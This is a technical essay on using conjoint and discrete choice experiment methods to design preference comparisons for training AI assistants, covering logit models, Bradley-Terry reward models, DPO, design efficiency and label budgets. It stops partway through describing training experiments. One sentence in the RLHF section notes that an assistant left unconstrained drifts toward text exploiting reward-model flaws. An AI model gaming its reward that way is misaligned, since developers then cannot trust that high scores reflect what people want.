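# Eliciting value tradeoffs for AI assistants with conjoint and discrete choice methods

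## Pairwise labels, choice experiments and the model they share

Conjoint analysis and discrete choice experiments are survey methods for measuring how people trade one property of a thing against another. A researcher systematically varies several properties at once to create descriptions of options, asks people to choose between the options repeatedly, and works out from their choices how much each property counts. Companies use the methods to design and price products, and health economists use them to find out what patients want from a treatment. The two names come from different fields but now refer to much the same procedure, a choice experiment.

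Companies that build AI assistants collect choices too. A labeler reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the company trains the assistant on the picks. A model generates the responses, and usually nobody plans how they differ. This is ad hoc pairwise labeling, and even many such labels may not show how much accuracy people would give up for a shorter answer, or how much depth for a more careful one. Choice experiments are designed to measure such tradeoffs. It is less clear whether their designs would recover people's tradeoffs about assistants with fewer labels, or with better ones. Comparing the two methods is at least reasonable, because both use the same statistical model.

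### How developers use pairwise labels

A pairwise label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update it was Cyril Ramaphosa, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

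The interfaces that collect these preferences vary. *Lecture 8* of Nathan Lambert's course on training from human feedback shows an eight-point scale without a tie from Anthropic's early work, a public leaderboard with a tie button, and a thumbs up or down. Before training, almost everyone reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected", which removes most of that detail. The labels are also expensive. Lambert puts a typical contract with a labeling vendor at around $500,000, and much of the first batches is discarded while buyer and vendor settle on instructions.

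Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns the labels into a trained assistant in stages. Developers start from a language model that they have already fine-tuned on good example answers. They take a copy of a pretrained model, remove its last layer and attach a new one that outputs a single number. This is the reward model, and they train it on the labels until it tends to give the preferred response the higher score. Then the assistant writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (often proximal policy optimization, PPO) shifts the assistant toward responses that score well. Left alone, the assistant would drift toward text that exploits flaws in the reward model. So developers subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model:

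average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets by without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues give the derivation. Write π(y|x) for the chance that the assistant gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the same chance under the starting model. The assistant that maximizes the objective above gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), where r is the reward. Solving for the reward gives

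r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is hard to compute because Z(x) sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Developers can therefore put the log ratios into the formula for the chance of a preference and train the assistant on the labels in one step. The reward is still there, but it is now implicit in the assistant's own probabilities.

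### What a bare label leaves out

The answer about the South African president was correct, longer and more cautious, so one label cannot show which of these properties the labeller preferred. More labels of the same kind help only to the extent that the three properties vary independently in the models' responses, and they may not do so much if the more accurate models are also wordier. Survey researchers know this problem well. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) discuss an experiment in which researchers changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together, and could not tell afterwards which of them had affected people's attitudes. They call such bundled properties "aliased".

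A label also doesn't record how strong a preference is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake with fixing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version in both cases, so the data record both preferences in the same way. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm that uses only these labels can always find the best available model, because choosing a model means weighing a gain on one prompt against a loss on another, and the labels don't contain that comparison. They then asked five labelers how much they would pay to move from the worse response to the better one, and collected over 25,000 such judgments. Each took roughly 6 to 10% longer than simply picking the better response. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained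 on picks. This test favors the model trained on amounts because it measures how well each model predicts amounts, and the labelers didn't pay real money, but the proof doesn't depend on the test.

Part of the same objection applies to choice experiments, since they too usually record only which option people pick. They address this by putting competing improvements in the same comparison. Someone who has to choose between an answer with a spelling mistake and an answer with dangerous advice shows which fault matters more to them, and many such choices, with the severity of both faults varied, show roughly how much more. This works for properties that can appear side by side, but it does not settle how much a prompt about medication should count against a prompt about a poem.

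Some people have no clear preference to report. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish conflict, where a person has strong reasons on both sides, from indifference, where the person has no real reason on either. Forcing a choice makes both look like a preference. In their simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn what they wanted, though real people are likely to report indecision less consistently than simulated ones.

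### Choice experiments

To design a choice experiment, a researcher chooses the attributes that will vary between options and a few levels, or possible values, for each. Length might be an attribute of an assistant's answer, with the levels "short" and "long". A profile is one option, described by a level on every attribute. The researcher puts two or more profiles into a choice set, asks a person to pick one, and repeats this with new sets. In *From Prompts to Preferences*, Brauner (2026) describes the usual format as a table with a column for each option and a row for each attribute. He warns that tables can lead people to look at only one or two rows, a problem called attribute non-attendance. His software can instead have a language model write each profile as a short text.

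Some choice sets include an opt-out. In an example from NYU Stern's *Multinomial Choice Models*, shoppers choose one of three brands or "None". For an assistant, the opt-out might be "I would use neither answer". Without it, a person who finds both answers useless still has to pick one, so the data can show which answer is better but not whether either is any good.

The number of possible profiles grows quickly with the number of attributes. In one experiment by Hainmueller and colleagues, 311 people each chose between six pairs of imaginary presidential candidates, who differed in religion, age, income and five other attributes. Six of the attributes had six levels and two had two, which makes 186,624 possible candidates. Participants saw fewer than 4,000 candidates in total, which Hainmueller and colleagues drew at random. The older practice is to calculate which small set of comparisons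 to use. For example, a D-efficient design minimizes the joint uncertainty about the effects of all the attributes.

The idea that a choice is a noisy measurement of some underlying value comes from the psychologists Louis Thurstone and, later, Duncan Luce. In ACCESS Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden credits them and Jacob Marschak with the ideas he turned into the multinomial logit model, a practical tool for analyzing data on real choices. Conjoint analysis goes back to work by Luce and John Tukey in 1964, and Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought it into marketing in 1971.

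### From random utility to the logit

Suppose a person compares answers A and B. Random utility theory splits the value of each answer into a part that the researcher can model, V, and an error ε for everything else, such as a passing mood, a phrase that grated or a misreading:

U(A) = V(A) + ε(A)

U(B) = V(B) + ε(B)

The person picks A when U(A) is larger than U(B). This happens when ε(B) is smaller than ε(A) + d, where d is the modelled advantage, V(A) − V(B). The probability of this depends on how the errors are distributed. In the logit model, the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, for which the chance of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

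If ε(A) happens to equal x, the chance that A wins is exp(−exp(−(x + d))). Now average over all values of x, weighting each by its Gumbel density, exp(−x) × exp(−exp(−x)). With the substitution t = exp(−x) the average becomes the integral of exp(−t(1 + exp(−d))) over t from zero to infinity, and that is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

This is the logistic function. It gives 50% when the two answers are equally good and approaches 100% as A's advantage grows. *Discrete Choice and Limited Dependent Variables* gives a shorter derivation, which starts from the fact that the difference of two independent Gumbel errors has a logistic distribution. If the errors are normally distributed instead, the result is the probit model, which behaves much the same in most data.

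With more than two options, the probability of choosing option i is exp(V(i)) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all options in the choice set. The derivation from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, uses the fact that the highest of several utilities with Gumbel errors is itself Gumbel-distributed, so a choice among many options can be treated as a choice between one option and the best of the rest.

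In a choice experiment, V is a sum to which each attribute level adds a fixed weight, which conjoint analysts call a part-worth. The researcher finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

### The same model in reward training

Reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

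This is the two-option logit with r in place of V. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that the Bradley-Terry form corresponds to Gumbel noise, the assumption just used. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes minimizing the reward model's training loss as maximum likelihood estimation of a choice model.

A conjoint analyst writes V as a weighted sum of a few named attributes, whereas a reward model computes r from the text with a neural network. Liu and colleagues show that the network's last layer also computes a weighted sum of features, and that fitting this layer alone amounts to logistic regression on the differences in features between two responses. A conjoint analyst runs the same regression. But a small Llama model has 4,096 of these features, all unlabelled, and developers usually train the layers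 below as well. The reward model contains tradeoffs between accuracy, length and tone, but nobody can read them directly from its weights.

The neural network also has an advantage, because it can score any text without anyone deciding beforehand what matters. A sum over four attributes doesn't capture that a joke isn't funny or that a correct answer is patronizing.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Each answer has four attributes, each with two possible levels. An attribute's weight is how much its better level adds to the answer's utility.

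| Attribute | Lower level (adds 0) | Higher level | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% of claims correct | 95% of claims correct | 1.2 |
| Depth | shallow | deep | 0.6 |
| Brevity | long | short | 0.4 |
| Caution | incautious | cautious | 0.3 |

An accurate, long, cautious, shallow answer scores 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5. A less accurate, short, incautious, deep answer scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. The difference is 0.5, and 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) is about 0.62, so people pick the accurate answer about 62% of the time. The other 38% of choices reflect everything the four attributes leave out, so they aren't really mistakes.

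Dividing one attribute's weight by another's gives a tradeoff rate, which is how much of the second attribute a person would give up for one unit of the first. Ten points of accuracy add 1.2 to utility, so one point adds 0.12 if utility rises evenly between the two levels. Brevity is then worth 0.4 / 0.12, or about 3.3 points of accuracy. Someone with these weights would be indifferent between a long answer with 95% of its claims correct and a short one with about 91.7% correct. Depth is worth 5 points of accuracy and caution 2.5. When the second attribute is a price, economists call this rate willingness to pay.

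### What the model assumes

Additive utility means that brevity adds 0.4 to the utility of every answer, deep or shallow. That may well be false, since people could welcome a short answer to a simple question but find one irritating when the question is complex. Researchers can add a separate weight for a combination of levels, but estimating each extra weight takes more data.

Because the errors are assumed to be independent, the ratio between the chances of choosing two options never depends on what else is on offer. If a third answer that merely paraphrases the accurate one is added to the choice set, the formula lowers the predicted share of the less accurate answer from 38% to 23%, although hardly anyone who liked it has a new reason to switch. Near-copies are common among a language model's outputs, and Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward learned with the Bradley-Terry model can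 shift with the number of paraphrases in the pool. Errors can also be correlated across one person's choices, since someone who hates bullet points hates them in every task. Mixed logit models relax this part of the assumption by letting weights vary from person to person.

The weights also have no natural unit. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* shows that choices identify only the product of each weight and a scale parameter, which is large when the errors are small. If people with the same values as in the example read half as carefully, so that their scale is half as large, their estimated weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15, and they pick the more accurate answer only 56% of the time. Their tradeoff rate is still 3.3 points, because the scale cancels in a ratio. This is a good reason to report ratios rather than raw weights, which would wrongly suggest that the careless readers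 care less about accuracy. Reward modelling has a version of the same parameter, an annotator-specific factor that multiplies the reward difference and represents how reliably a person's picks follow it.

Utilities also have no natural zero. The tutorial *A simple model of choice* (2019) shows that adding 50 to every utility does not change any choice probability. Analysts therefore fix the utility of one option, often the opt-out, and measure the others relative to it.

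All this assumes that there is a single scale of value to estimate. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists transitivity among the assumptions of Bradley-Terry (someone who prefers A to B and B to C will mostly prefer A to C) and adds that it fails in practice. The fitted scores still mean something when people disagree with each other. Halpern and colleagues restate an older theorem that, with unlimited data and a freely adjustable score for every response, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda score, the chance that a response beats a random rival from the pool. A bland answer that most people find acceptable can therefore outrank one that many love and some hate.

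### The average marginal component effect

Hainmueller and colleagues wanted a quantity that does not depend on the logit model being correct, so they defined the average marginal component effect (AMCE). The AMCE is the average change in the probability that a person picks a profile when one attribute switches from one level to another and the rest stay the same. This average is over people, the profile's other attributes, and the profiles it competes with.

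The AMCE is easy to estimate when the profiles are random and the attributes independent. For brevity, it is the share of short profiles that people picked minus the share of long profiles that they picked. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) show in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* that an ordinary linear regression on the attribute levels gives the same quantity, even if preferences are not additive. The remaining assumptions are that a person's choice does not depend on earlier tasks or on which profile is on the left. A researcher can check both in the data.

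In the illustrative example, with all sixteen profiles equally likely, the AMCE is about 25 percentage points for accuracy, 12 for depth, 8 for brevity and 6 for caution. The 8 points for brevity are the increase in an answer's chance of being chosen over a random rival, which may itself be short. This differs from the chance that a short answer beats an otherwise identical long one, which is 60%.

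Unlike a weight, an attribute's AMCE depends on the values that the other attributes take. Suppose the less accurate answers had 55% of claims correct instead of 85%, with each point of accuracy worth as much as before. Accuracy would then decide most comparisons between answers that differed in it, and the AMCE of brevity would fall from 8 points to about 5, although its weight is still 0.4. Accuracy's own AMCE would rise only to 49, close to its ceiling of 50. Treating the ratio of the two AMCEs as a tradeoff rate would make brevity seem worth about 4 points of accuracy instead of 3.3. Hainmueller and colleagues regard this dependence as both a strength and a weakness, because researchers can average over a realistic mix of profiles but have to decide what a realistic mix is. For an assistant, an obvious candidate is the mix of answers it produces, but that changes with each new model.

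The AMCE also averages over people, so its sign can differ from the majority's preference. If three people in ten strongly prefer short answers and the other seven slightly prefer long ones, the AMCE of brevity can be positive.

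## Why designed comparisons can need fewer labels

A researcher can calculate roughly how precise the estimated weights will be before anyone labels a pair. The calculation needs only the logit model, a list of the planned pairs and a guess at the weights. It shows where ad hoc pairwise labeling wastes labels and when the waste is small.

### The information in one label

The vector x represents the attribute differences between two answers, A and B. Each entry is +1 if A has the higher level of that attribute, −1 if B does, and 0 if they match. In the logit model, x and the weights determine p, the probability that a person picks A.

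A label is informative when its likelihood changes a lot as the weights change, because wrong weights then fit it noticeably worse. The slope of the log-likelihood is (y − p)x, where y is 1 if the person picked A and 0 if they picked B. Fisher information, the standard measure, is the variance of this slope. Since y has variance p(1 − p), one label carries

information = p(1 − p)xx′

Here the matrix xx′ contains the product of every two attribute differences. Liu and colleagues give the same formula for reward models, with the network's features in place of named attributes. Information adds up across independent labels. Inverting the total gives the approximate variances of the estimated weights, and the square roots of these variances are the standard errors.

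Suppose the weights are close to zero, so that people split about evenly on every pair and p(1 − p) is 0.25. If the two answers differ in brevity in all 400 pairs of a survey, the total information about brevity's weight is 400 × 0.25 = 100, and the standard error is 1/√100, or 0.10. If they differ in only half of the pairs, the standard error is 0.14, and the researcher needs 800 labels to bring it back to 0.10. Drawing short and long answers at random with equal chances gives pairs that differ about half the time. If 90% of a model's answers are long, only 18% of random pairs contain one short and one long answer, and the researcher needs about 2,200 labels for the same standard error.

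With the attribute differences held fixed, lopsided pairs also give less information per label. When one answer wins 95% of the time, p(1 − p) is 0.0475, so the label carries about a fifth of the information of a label on an even pair. Widening a difference, say from 10 points of accuracy to 20, makes a pair less even but can still add information, because information is proportional to the square of the difference times p(1 − p). For a single attribute, information peaks when the better answer wins about 92% of the time, so a researcher who made pairs even by shrinking the differences would lose precision.

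### When brevity and depth move together

A model's deeper answers are usually longer. Suppose that brevity and depth both differ in all 400 pairs, but that in 380 of them the shorter answer is also the shallower one. The two differences then have a correlation of −0.9. Only the other 20 pairs compare a shorter, deeper answer with a longer, shallower one, so the researcher has to rely mostly on those 20 to separate the weights of brevity and depth.

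The two diagonal entries of the information matrix are still 100, but the off-diagonal entries are now −90. Inverting the matrix gives each weight a variance of 1 / (100 × (1 − 0.9²)), or about 0.053, which is 5.3 times the 0.010 that uncorrelated differences would give. The standard error rises from 0.10 to 0.23, and the researcher needs about 2,100 labels to bring it back to 0.10.

| Correlation between brevity and depth | Variance, relative to no correlation | Labels for a standard error of 0.10 |
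|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 400 |
| −0.5 | 1.3 | 530 |
| −0.7 | 2.0 | 780 |
| −0.9 | 5.3 | 2,100 |
| −0.95 | 10.3 | 4,100 |

The correlation of −0.9 is an assumption, and the case for designed comparisons depends heavily on it. If the correlation were −0.5, a researcher could collect a third more labels instead, which may well cost less than writing special responses. With more than two attributes, the number of extra labels needed depends on how well all the others together predict the differences in one of them, so several mild correlations can have the same effect as one strong correlation.

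The correlation affects some tradeoff rates more than others. The errors in the weights on brevity and depth move together, so a sample that overstates the value of one will usually overstate the other, and their ratio is affected less than either weight alone. The errors don't offset in this way for the rate between brevity and accuracy. If brevity is worth 3.3 points of accuracy, as in the four-attribute example, 400 labels with uncorrelated differences give a 95% interval of very roughly 1.6 to 5.1 points. With the correlated labels, the interval runs from just below zero to about 7, so the researcher couldn't be sure that people prefer short answers.

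### Orthogonality, balance and D-error

A design is orthogonal when each attribute varies independently of the others, which keeps the off-diagonal entries near zero. It has level balance when every level of an attribute appears equally often, which helps avoid the shortage of short answers described above. The HIV care survey in *Client preferences for HIV Care Coordination Program features in New York City* had four attributes with three or four levels each, and used software that aims for both properties.

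Showing every possible combination would guarantee both properties but is rarely practical. Researchers often use a fractional factorial design instead, which is a subset of the combinations that keeps the attributes uncorrelated. They can divide it into blocks and give each person one block. *Efficiency and Sample Size Requirements* describes this as the usual way health researchers reduce the number of respondents they need.

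An exactly orthogonal subset doesn't always exist, especially once a researcher rules out absurd combinations. Researchers can compare imperfect designs by their D-error, which is the determinant of the variance matrix raised to the power 1/k, where k is the number of weights. The determinant grows with the volume of the region in which the true weights plausibly lie, so a D-efficient design makes that region small.

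For the 400 labels on brevity and depth, D-error is 0.010 without correlation and 0.023 with a correlation of −0.9. That is a 2.3-fold increase, while the variance of each weight increases 5.3-fold. D-error increases less because the correlated pairs measure the difference between the two weights very well, which partly offsets how badly they measure the sum. A researcher who mainly wants one tradeoff rate should check the standard errors of the weights in it as well as D-error, or could use an A-optimal design, which minimizes the sum of the variances.

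Software usually finds a good design by trial and error. *Simulated Annealing for Model-Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies* (Mao and Kessels, 2026) describes coordinate exchange as the common method. The program starts from a random design, tries every level of every attribute in every profile, and keeps a change if it lowers the error. It stops when a full pass brings no improvement, so the final design may be better only than designs similar to it. Mao and Kessels instead use simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse design so that it can keep searching for a better one.

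### Using guesses about the weights

The factor p(1 − p) depends on the weights, which the researcher is trying to estimate. The simplest workaround is to assume that the weights are all zero, which gives a utility-neutral design. A local design uses one specific guess at the weights, and does well if the guess is good but can do badly otherwise. A Bayesian D-efficient design uses a distribution of guesses. The program draws many sets of weights from it, computes D-error for each, and looks for the comparisons with the lowest average D-error.

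With the weights of the four-attribute example, an answer that is better on everything wins 92% of the time, and such a pair carries 28% of the information of an evenly matched one. A pair is almost even when one answer is better on accuracy and the other is better on depth, brevity and caution. But if every pair were like that, the four attributes would be perfectly correlated and nobody could estimate their weights separately. D-error accounts for both problems, so the program searches for pairs that are fairly even but still varied.

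How much this helps depends on how good the guesses are. Assele, Meulders and Vandebroek, in *Sample size selection for discrete choice experiments using design features*, cite earlier work by Rose and Bliemer in which efficient designs were better than orthogonal ones at producing statistically significant weights when reliable prior information was available. For AI assistants, a developer could get first guesses from a small pilot or from existing labels. Existing labels would give poor guesses for attributes that are correlated in natural responses, which is a reason to use a wide distribution for those attributes' weights.

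### Choosing pairs from a pool

AI developers often have a large pool of prompts with responses and want to know which pairs to send to labelers. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) calculate in advance how often to ask about each item in the pool. They extend a theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz to show that the allocation that minimizes joint uncertainty about the weights also minimizes the worst-case uncertainty in the predictions. Because the calculation leaves out p(1 − p), it amounts to a utility-neutral design.

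Their approach helps most when something important varies in only a few items. If one prompt in a thousand has responses that differ in caution, a developer who samples prompts evenly gets only one label in a thousand about caution. The optimal allocation gives that prompt a much larger share of the labels. Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that the best allocation never needs more than d(d + 1)/2 different items, where d is the number of features, no matter how large the pool is. With four features, the limit is 10 items. For a reward model with 4,096 features, it is about 8.4 million, too many for the guarantee to be much use.

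An adaptive design uses the answers as they come in. After each batch of labels, the developer refits the weights, recalculates the information in every remaining pair, and sends out the most informative pairs next, so bad initial guesses do less harm. Liu and colleagues describe methods that also choose the labeler. If one person's choices follow the reward differences half as closely as another's (a scale half as large), that person's label on an even pair carries about a quarter of the information, because the formula uses the square of the scale. Many of these methods assume that a labeler is equally reliable on every topic, though someone can be reliable on recipes and unreliable on tax law.

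The most useful pair to label depends on the purpose. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that D-optimal designs account only for the width of the confidence intervals, not where they lie. If the developer only wants to predict which response people prefer, a pair already has a clear winner when the interval for the difference between its responses is entirely above zero, even if that interval is wide. The next label is more useful on a pair whose interval is narrow but includes zero. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm picks the pair with the largest score, calculated as half the interval's width minus the size of the estimated difference.

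Zhao and Jun consider a case with d separate features, each of which appears alone in one comparison. All the weights are 1 except for one small weight ε. A method that only reduces overall uncertainty needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With ten features and a smallest weight of 0.1, that is 1,000 labels versus 110, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This case favours their method because nine of the ten comparisons are easy. The saving is also for identifying the preferred option in each comparison. A researcher who wants a tradeoff rate needs to know how large the nine clear weights are, which takes more labels for those comparisons.

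Adaptive selection also complicates statistical guarantees, because many standard confidence bounds assume that the choice of pairs did not depend on earlier answers. To get a valid guarantee for the final model, one of Zhao and Jun's algorithms ends by labeling all the pairs from its main rounds again, which roughly doubles the number of labels on those pairs. These methods also treat the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features, or approximate it that way. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how good this approximation is for deep networks, so it takes training experiments to find out how much of the gain remains.

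### How many people to ask

Many practitioners skip these calculations and use a rule of thumb. Orme (2019), in *Sample Size Issues for Conjoint Analysis*, attributes it to Johnson, who wrote the choice-based conjoint program sold by Sawtooth Software:

n = 500c / (ta)

Here n is the number of people, t the number of tasks each person does, a the number of options per task (not counting "none"), and c the largest number of levels of any attribute. If every attribute has two levels and each person compares ten pairs of answers, the rule gives 50 people and 500 labels, and each level appears 500 times. To study interactions between attributes, the researcher sets c to the largest product of two attributes' numbers of levels. For two attributes with four levels each, c is 16, and the rule gives 400 people if each still compares ten pairs.

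The rule does not depend on the size of the weights, although that size largely determines how many labels are enough. A two-sided 5% test has at least an 80% chance of detecting a weight only if the standard error is no more than the weight divided by 2.8. If a two-level attribute differs in half of the pairs, 500 labels are enough to detect a weight of about 0.35, but a weight of 0.2 takes about 1,600 and a weight of 0.1 about 6,300. Assele and colleagues compared several shortcuts, including this one, with the exact requirement for 5,199 simulated designs. Depending on the shortcut, 20 to 40% of the designs had less than 80% power, and all the shortcuts gave far too few labels when the smallest weight was below 0.2.

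Orme warns that 500 appearances per level was meant as a minimum for researchers who cannot afford more, and recommends 1,000 or more. Researchers still use the rule partly because the exact calculation is awkward. *Medical Brain Drain*, a study of medical students' job choices, used it as a benchmark for its main model, and explained that no generally accepted power formula exists for models in which weights vary between people. The study had 527 students, who each completed 16 tasks.

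The rule also treats ten tasks from one person as equal to one task from each of ten people. Johnson and Orme found that this was about right in some twenty commercial datasets, but Orme calls this equivalence ridiculous in the extreme case of one person doing 1,000 tasks. Labels from the same person share that person's tastes, so an analyst who treats them as independent will usually report standard errors that are too small. This is a particular risk for companies that collect thousands of labels from each of a few labelers.

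### Stopping when the answer is clear

A fixed sample size is often too small or too large, but checking the results every day and stopping once they are significant makes false positives more likely with ordinary tests. Molitor and colleagues simulated a choice experiment in which no attribute had any effect, and tested one effect after every ten people, from 100 people up to 2,500. By the end, the usual 5% test had produced at least one false positive in about 35% of the simulations.

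Their solution is anytime-valid inference, which replaces the usual test statistic with an e-process, a running measure of evidence that works like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. If the gambler starts with 1 dollar and can't go into debt, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, however they bet and whenever they stop. In the same way, if the attribute has no effect, the e-process has at most about a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The researcher can so check it after every label and stop as soon as it reaches 20. The corresponding intervals, called confidence sequences, are valid at all sample sizes simultaneously. In Molitor and colleagues' version, the guarantee is approximate and improves as the sample grows.

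A researcher can stop collecting labels when an effect differs clearly from zero, its interval is narrow enough, or both. For tradeoff rates, interval width is the better guide, because a researcher can know that people value brevity and still know little about how much accuracy they would give up for it.

In Molitor and colleagues' simulations, experiments with moderate effects often stopped early at least half of the time and saved more than a quarter of the planned sample on average. When the true effect was twice what the researcher had planned for, the saving was close to 65%. Early stopping avoids collecting more labels than necessary but doesn't make each label more informative, so a researcher can combine it with a design that does.

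Anytime-valid intervals allow early stopping but are wider than ordinary ones. Molitor and colleagues reanalyzed a survey in which 18,021 Europeans chose between asylum seekers. Ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, and anytime-valid intervals did so for 20. The effect of an applicant's reason for migrating was clear after about 400 people, while one country-of-origin effect took about 5,800. In a survey with many attributes, the smallest effect of interest therefore limits how much early stopping can reduce the sample.

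### What efficient pairs cost

All of these calculations assume that the scale stays the same across designs. But two answers that differ on every attribute are harder to compare than two that match on most. In *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018) report that people facing harder choices get confused or tired, fall back on simple shortcuts, choose less consistently, or drop out. In their experiments, letting some attributes match within a choice set reduced dropout by 30% and raised choice consistency by 30%. With color coding added, consistency rose by more than 60%.

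Information depends on the square of the scale, so if a 30% gain in consistency means a scale 1.3 times as large, each label on an even pair gives about 1.7 times as much information. That makes up for most of the twofold loss when an attribute differs in half of the pairs instead of all, and a 60% gain would more than make up for it. The surveys concerned health, and the figures may differ for people reading two long answers from an assistant. Still, the theoretical advantage of making every attribute differ in every pair could easily disappear in practice.

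Partial profiles take the same idea further by holding most attributes constant in each task. The survey plan in *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments* has 14 attributes but shows only four at a time, because 14 would be too many to compare at once. As a result, an average attribute can differ in at most 29% of the tasks, which nearly doubles its standard error compared with a design where it always differs.

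Overlap is also necessary for finding interactions. Suppose that brevity and depth have two levels each and differ in every pair. Each pair then compares either a short, deep answer with a long, shallow one, or a short, shallow answer with a long, deep one. No pair compares a short answer with a long one of the same depth, so we cannot tell from these choices whether brevity is worth more in a shallow answer than in a deep one. This design gives the lowest standard errors for the two main weights but no information about their interaction.

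Mao and Kessels give an example where this would matter. Patients can hardly say how bad a severe migraine is without knowing how long it lasts. Mao and Kessels also revisit a survey on health priorities. Its designers had planned for 12 interaction weights, but in the analysis the type of treatment interacted only with disease severity and the patient's age. Those interactions mattered more than some of the main effects. A design optimized for a model with no interactions would have been a poor choice, and one optimized for all 12 might have been too. Mao and Kessels therefore search for designs that do reasonably well under several possible models, and theirs performed well in simulations whichever model was true.

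### Estimating weights or predicting choices

Correlated attributes do much less harm if the developer only wants to predict which natural response people will prefer. With the 400 correlated labels, the predicted utility difference between a short, shallow answer and a long, deep one has a standard error of 0.10, compared with 0.14 for 400 uncorrelated labels. The correlated labels do better here because 380 of them are comparisons of this kind. But when the comparison is between a short, deep answer and a long, shallow one, their standard error is 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the uncorrelated labels.

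If future pairs have the same mix as the labelled ones, these differences cancel, and the predictions have the same average variance for both sets of labels. Some designs are chosen specifically to predict future choices well. G-optimal designs minimize the largest prediction variance over a chosen set of comparisons, and V-optimal designs minimize the average. Assele and colleagues cite a comparison in which G- and V-optimal designs predicted best, although they estimated the weights about as well as D-optimal designs did.

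A developer who trains an assistant on the fitted scores needs them to predict preferences among the responses it will give after training, as well as those it gives today. Training shifts the assistant toward responses that score well, and if people value both brevity and depth, a short, deep answer should score very well. Only 20 of the 400 correlated labels compare such an answer with a long, shallow one.

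## Training experiments with designed comparisons or attribute weights

The final test of a labeling plan is how well a model trained on those labels performs. Researchers fix a budget of labels, choose response pairs in different ways, train a model on each set, and compare the results. Nearly all of these experiments choose pairs based on a network's internal features, whereas choice experiments use named attributes such as length and caution. The results are therefore direct evidence about planned comparisons in general, but only indirect evidence about choice experiments.

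### Choosing pairs for the sake of the final assistant

Generating an extra response with a language model costs almost nothing, while human labels are expensive. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, therefore suggest generating many responses to each prompt and labeling only the most useful pairs. For example, eight responses to one prompt give 28 possible pairs, and a developer who can afford one label per prompt has to choose which pair to label.

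To define "useful", they look at an assistant's shortfall, which is how far it falls below the best possible value of the RLHF objective (reward minus the penalty for distance from the starting model). They prove that if DPO trains an assistant on n labels, and n is large enough, then with high probability

shortfall ≤ (C/n) × tr(IΣ⁻¹)

Here C is a constant and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Σ is the average of gg′ over the planned pairs, where g is the difference between two responses' features. Σ is the information matrix from the earlier calculations without the factor p(1 − p). The matrix denoted by I describes how much the features vary among the best assistant's own responses to a prompt.

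The proof has two main steps. First, near the best assistant, the shortfall grows with the square of the errors in the parameters, and errors on features that vary more among the responses increase it more. Second, these errors shrink as nΣ grows. Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, averaged over the possible true rewards, so no other way of using the same labels can do better by more than a constant factor.

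When the features are uncorrelated, the trace is the sum, over all features, of the feature's variance among the responses divided by its average squared difference in the labelled pairs. The developer can therefore reduce the trace by choosing pairs that differ in the features that vary most among the responses. Halving the trace has the same effect on the bound as doubling the number of labels.

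Both I and Σ depend on the best assistant, which nobody has trained yet, so Han and colleagues use the starting model's parameters instead. They prove that this worsens the result by at most a constant factor, whose size depends on how far the best assistant is from the starting model.

### Tests on simulated, film-review and human-labelled data

Han and colleagues first simulated choices among items with known rewards, which let them calculate the shortfall exactly. They compared their design with two simpler rules, one that draws pairs uniformly and one that draws items in proportion to how often the starting model produces them. The second rule, which is the closest to ad hoc pairwise labeling, did poorly and barely improved with more labels. The uniform rule improved with more labels but still trailed the design. A second simulation, in which rewards depended on features of the prompt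 and the item, gave similar results. In both simulations the starting model strongly favored some items, and in the first the rewards were also nearly equal. These conditions put ad hoc labeling at a disadvantage.

The next test used GPT-2-large, a small and old language model, to write film reviews, and used a sentiment classifier in place of human judgments. In the first version, the model wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and only 175 of the resulting pairs could be judged. In the second, it wrote eight responses to each of 175 prompts, and only one pair per prompt could be judged. The benchmark used the first 175 pairs in the first version and the first two responses to each prompt in the second, which amounts to choosing at random. The planned pairs gave a better balance of reward and distance from the starting model in both versions, over 30 independent runs of the first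 and 80 of the second.

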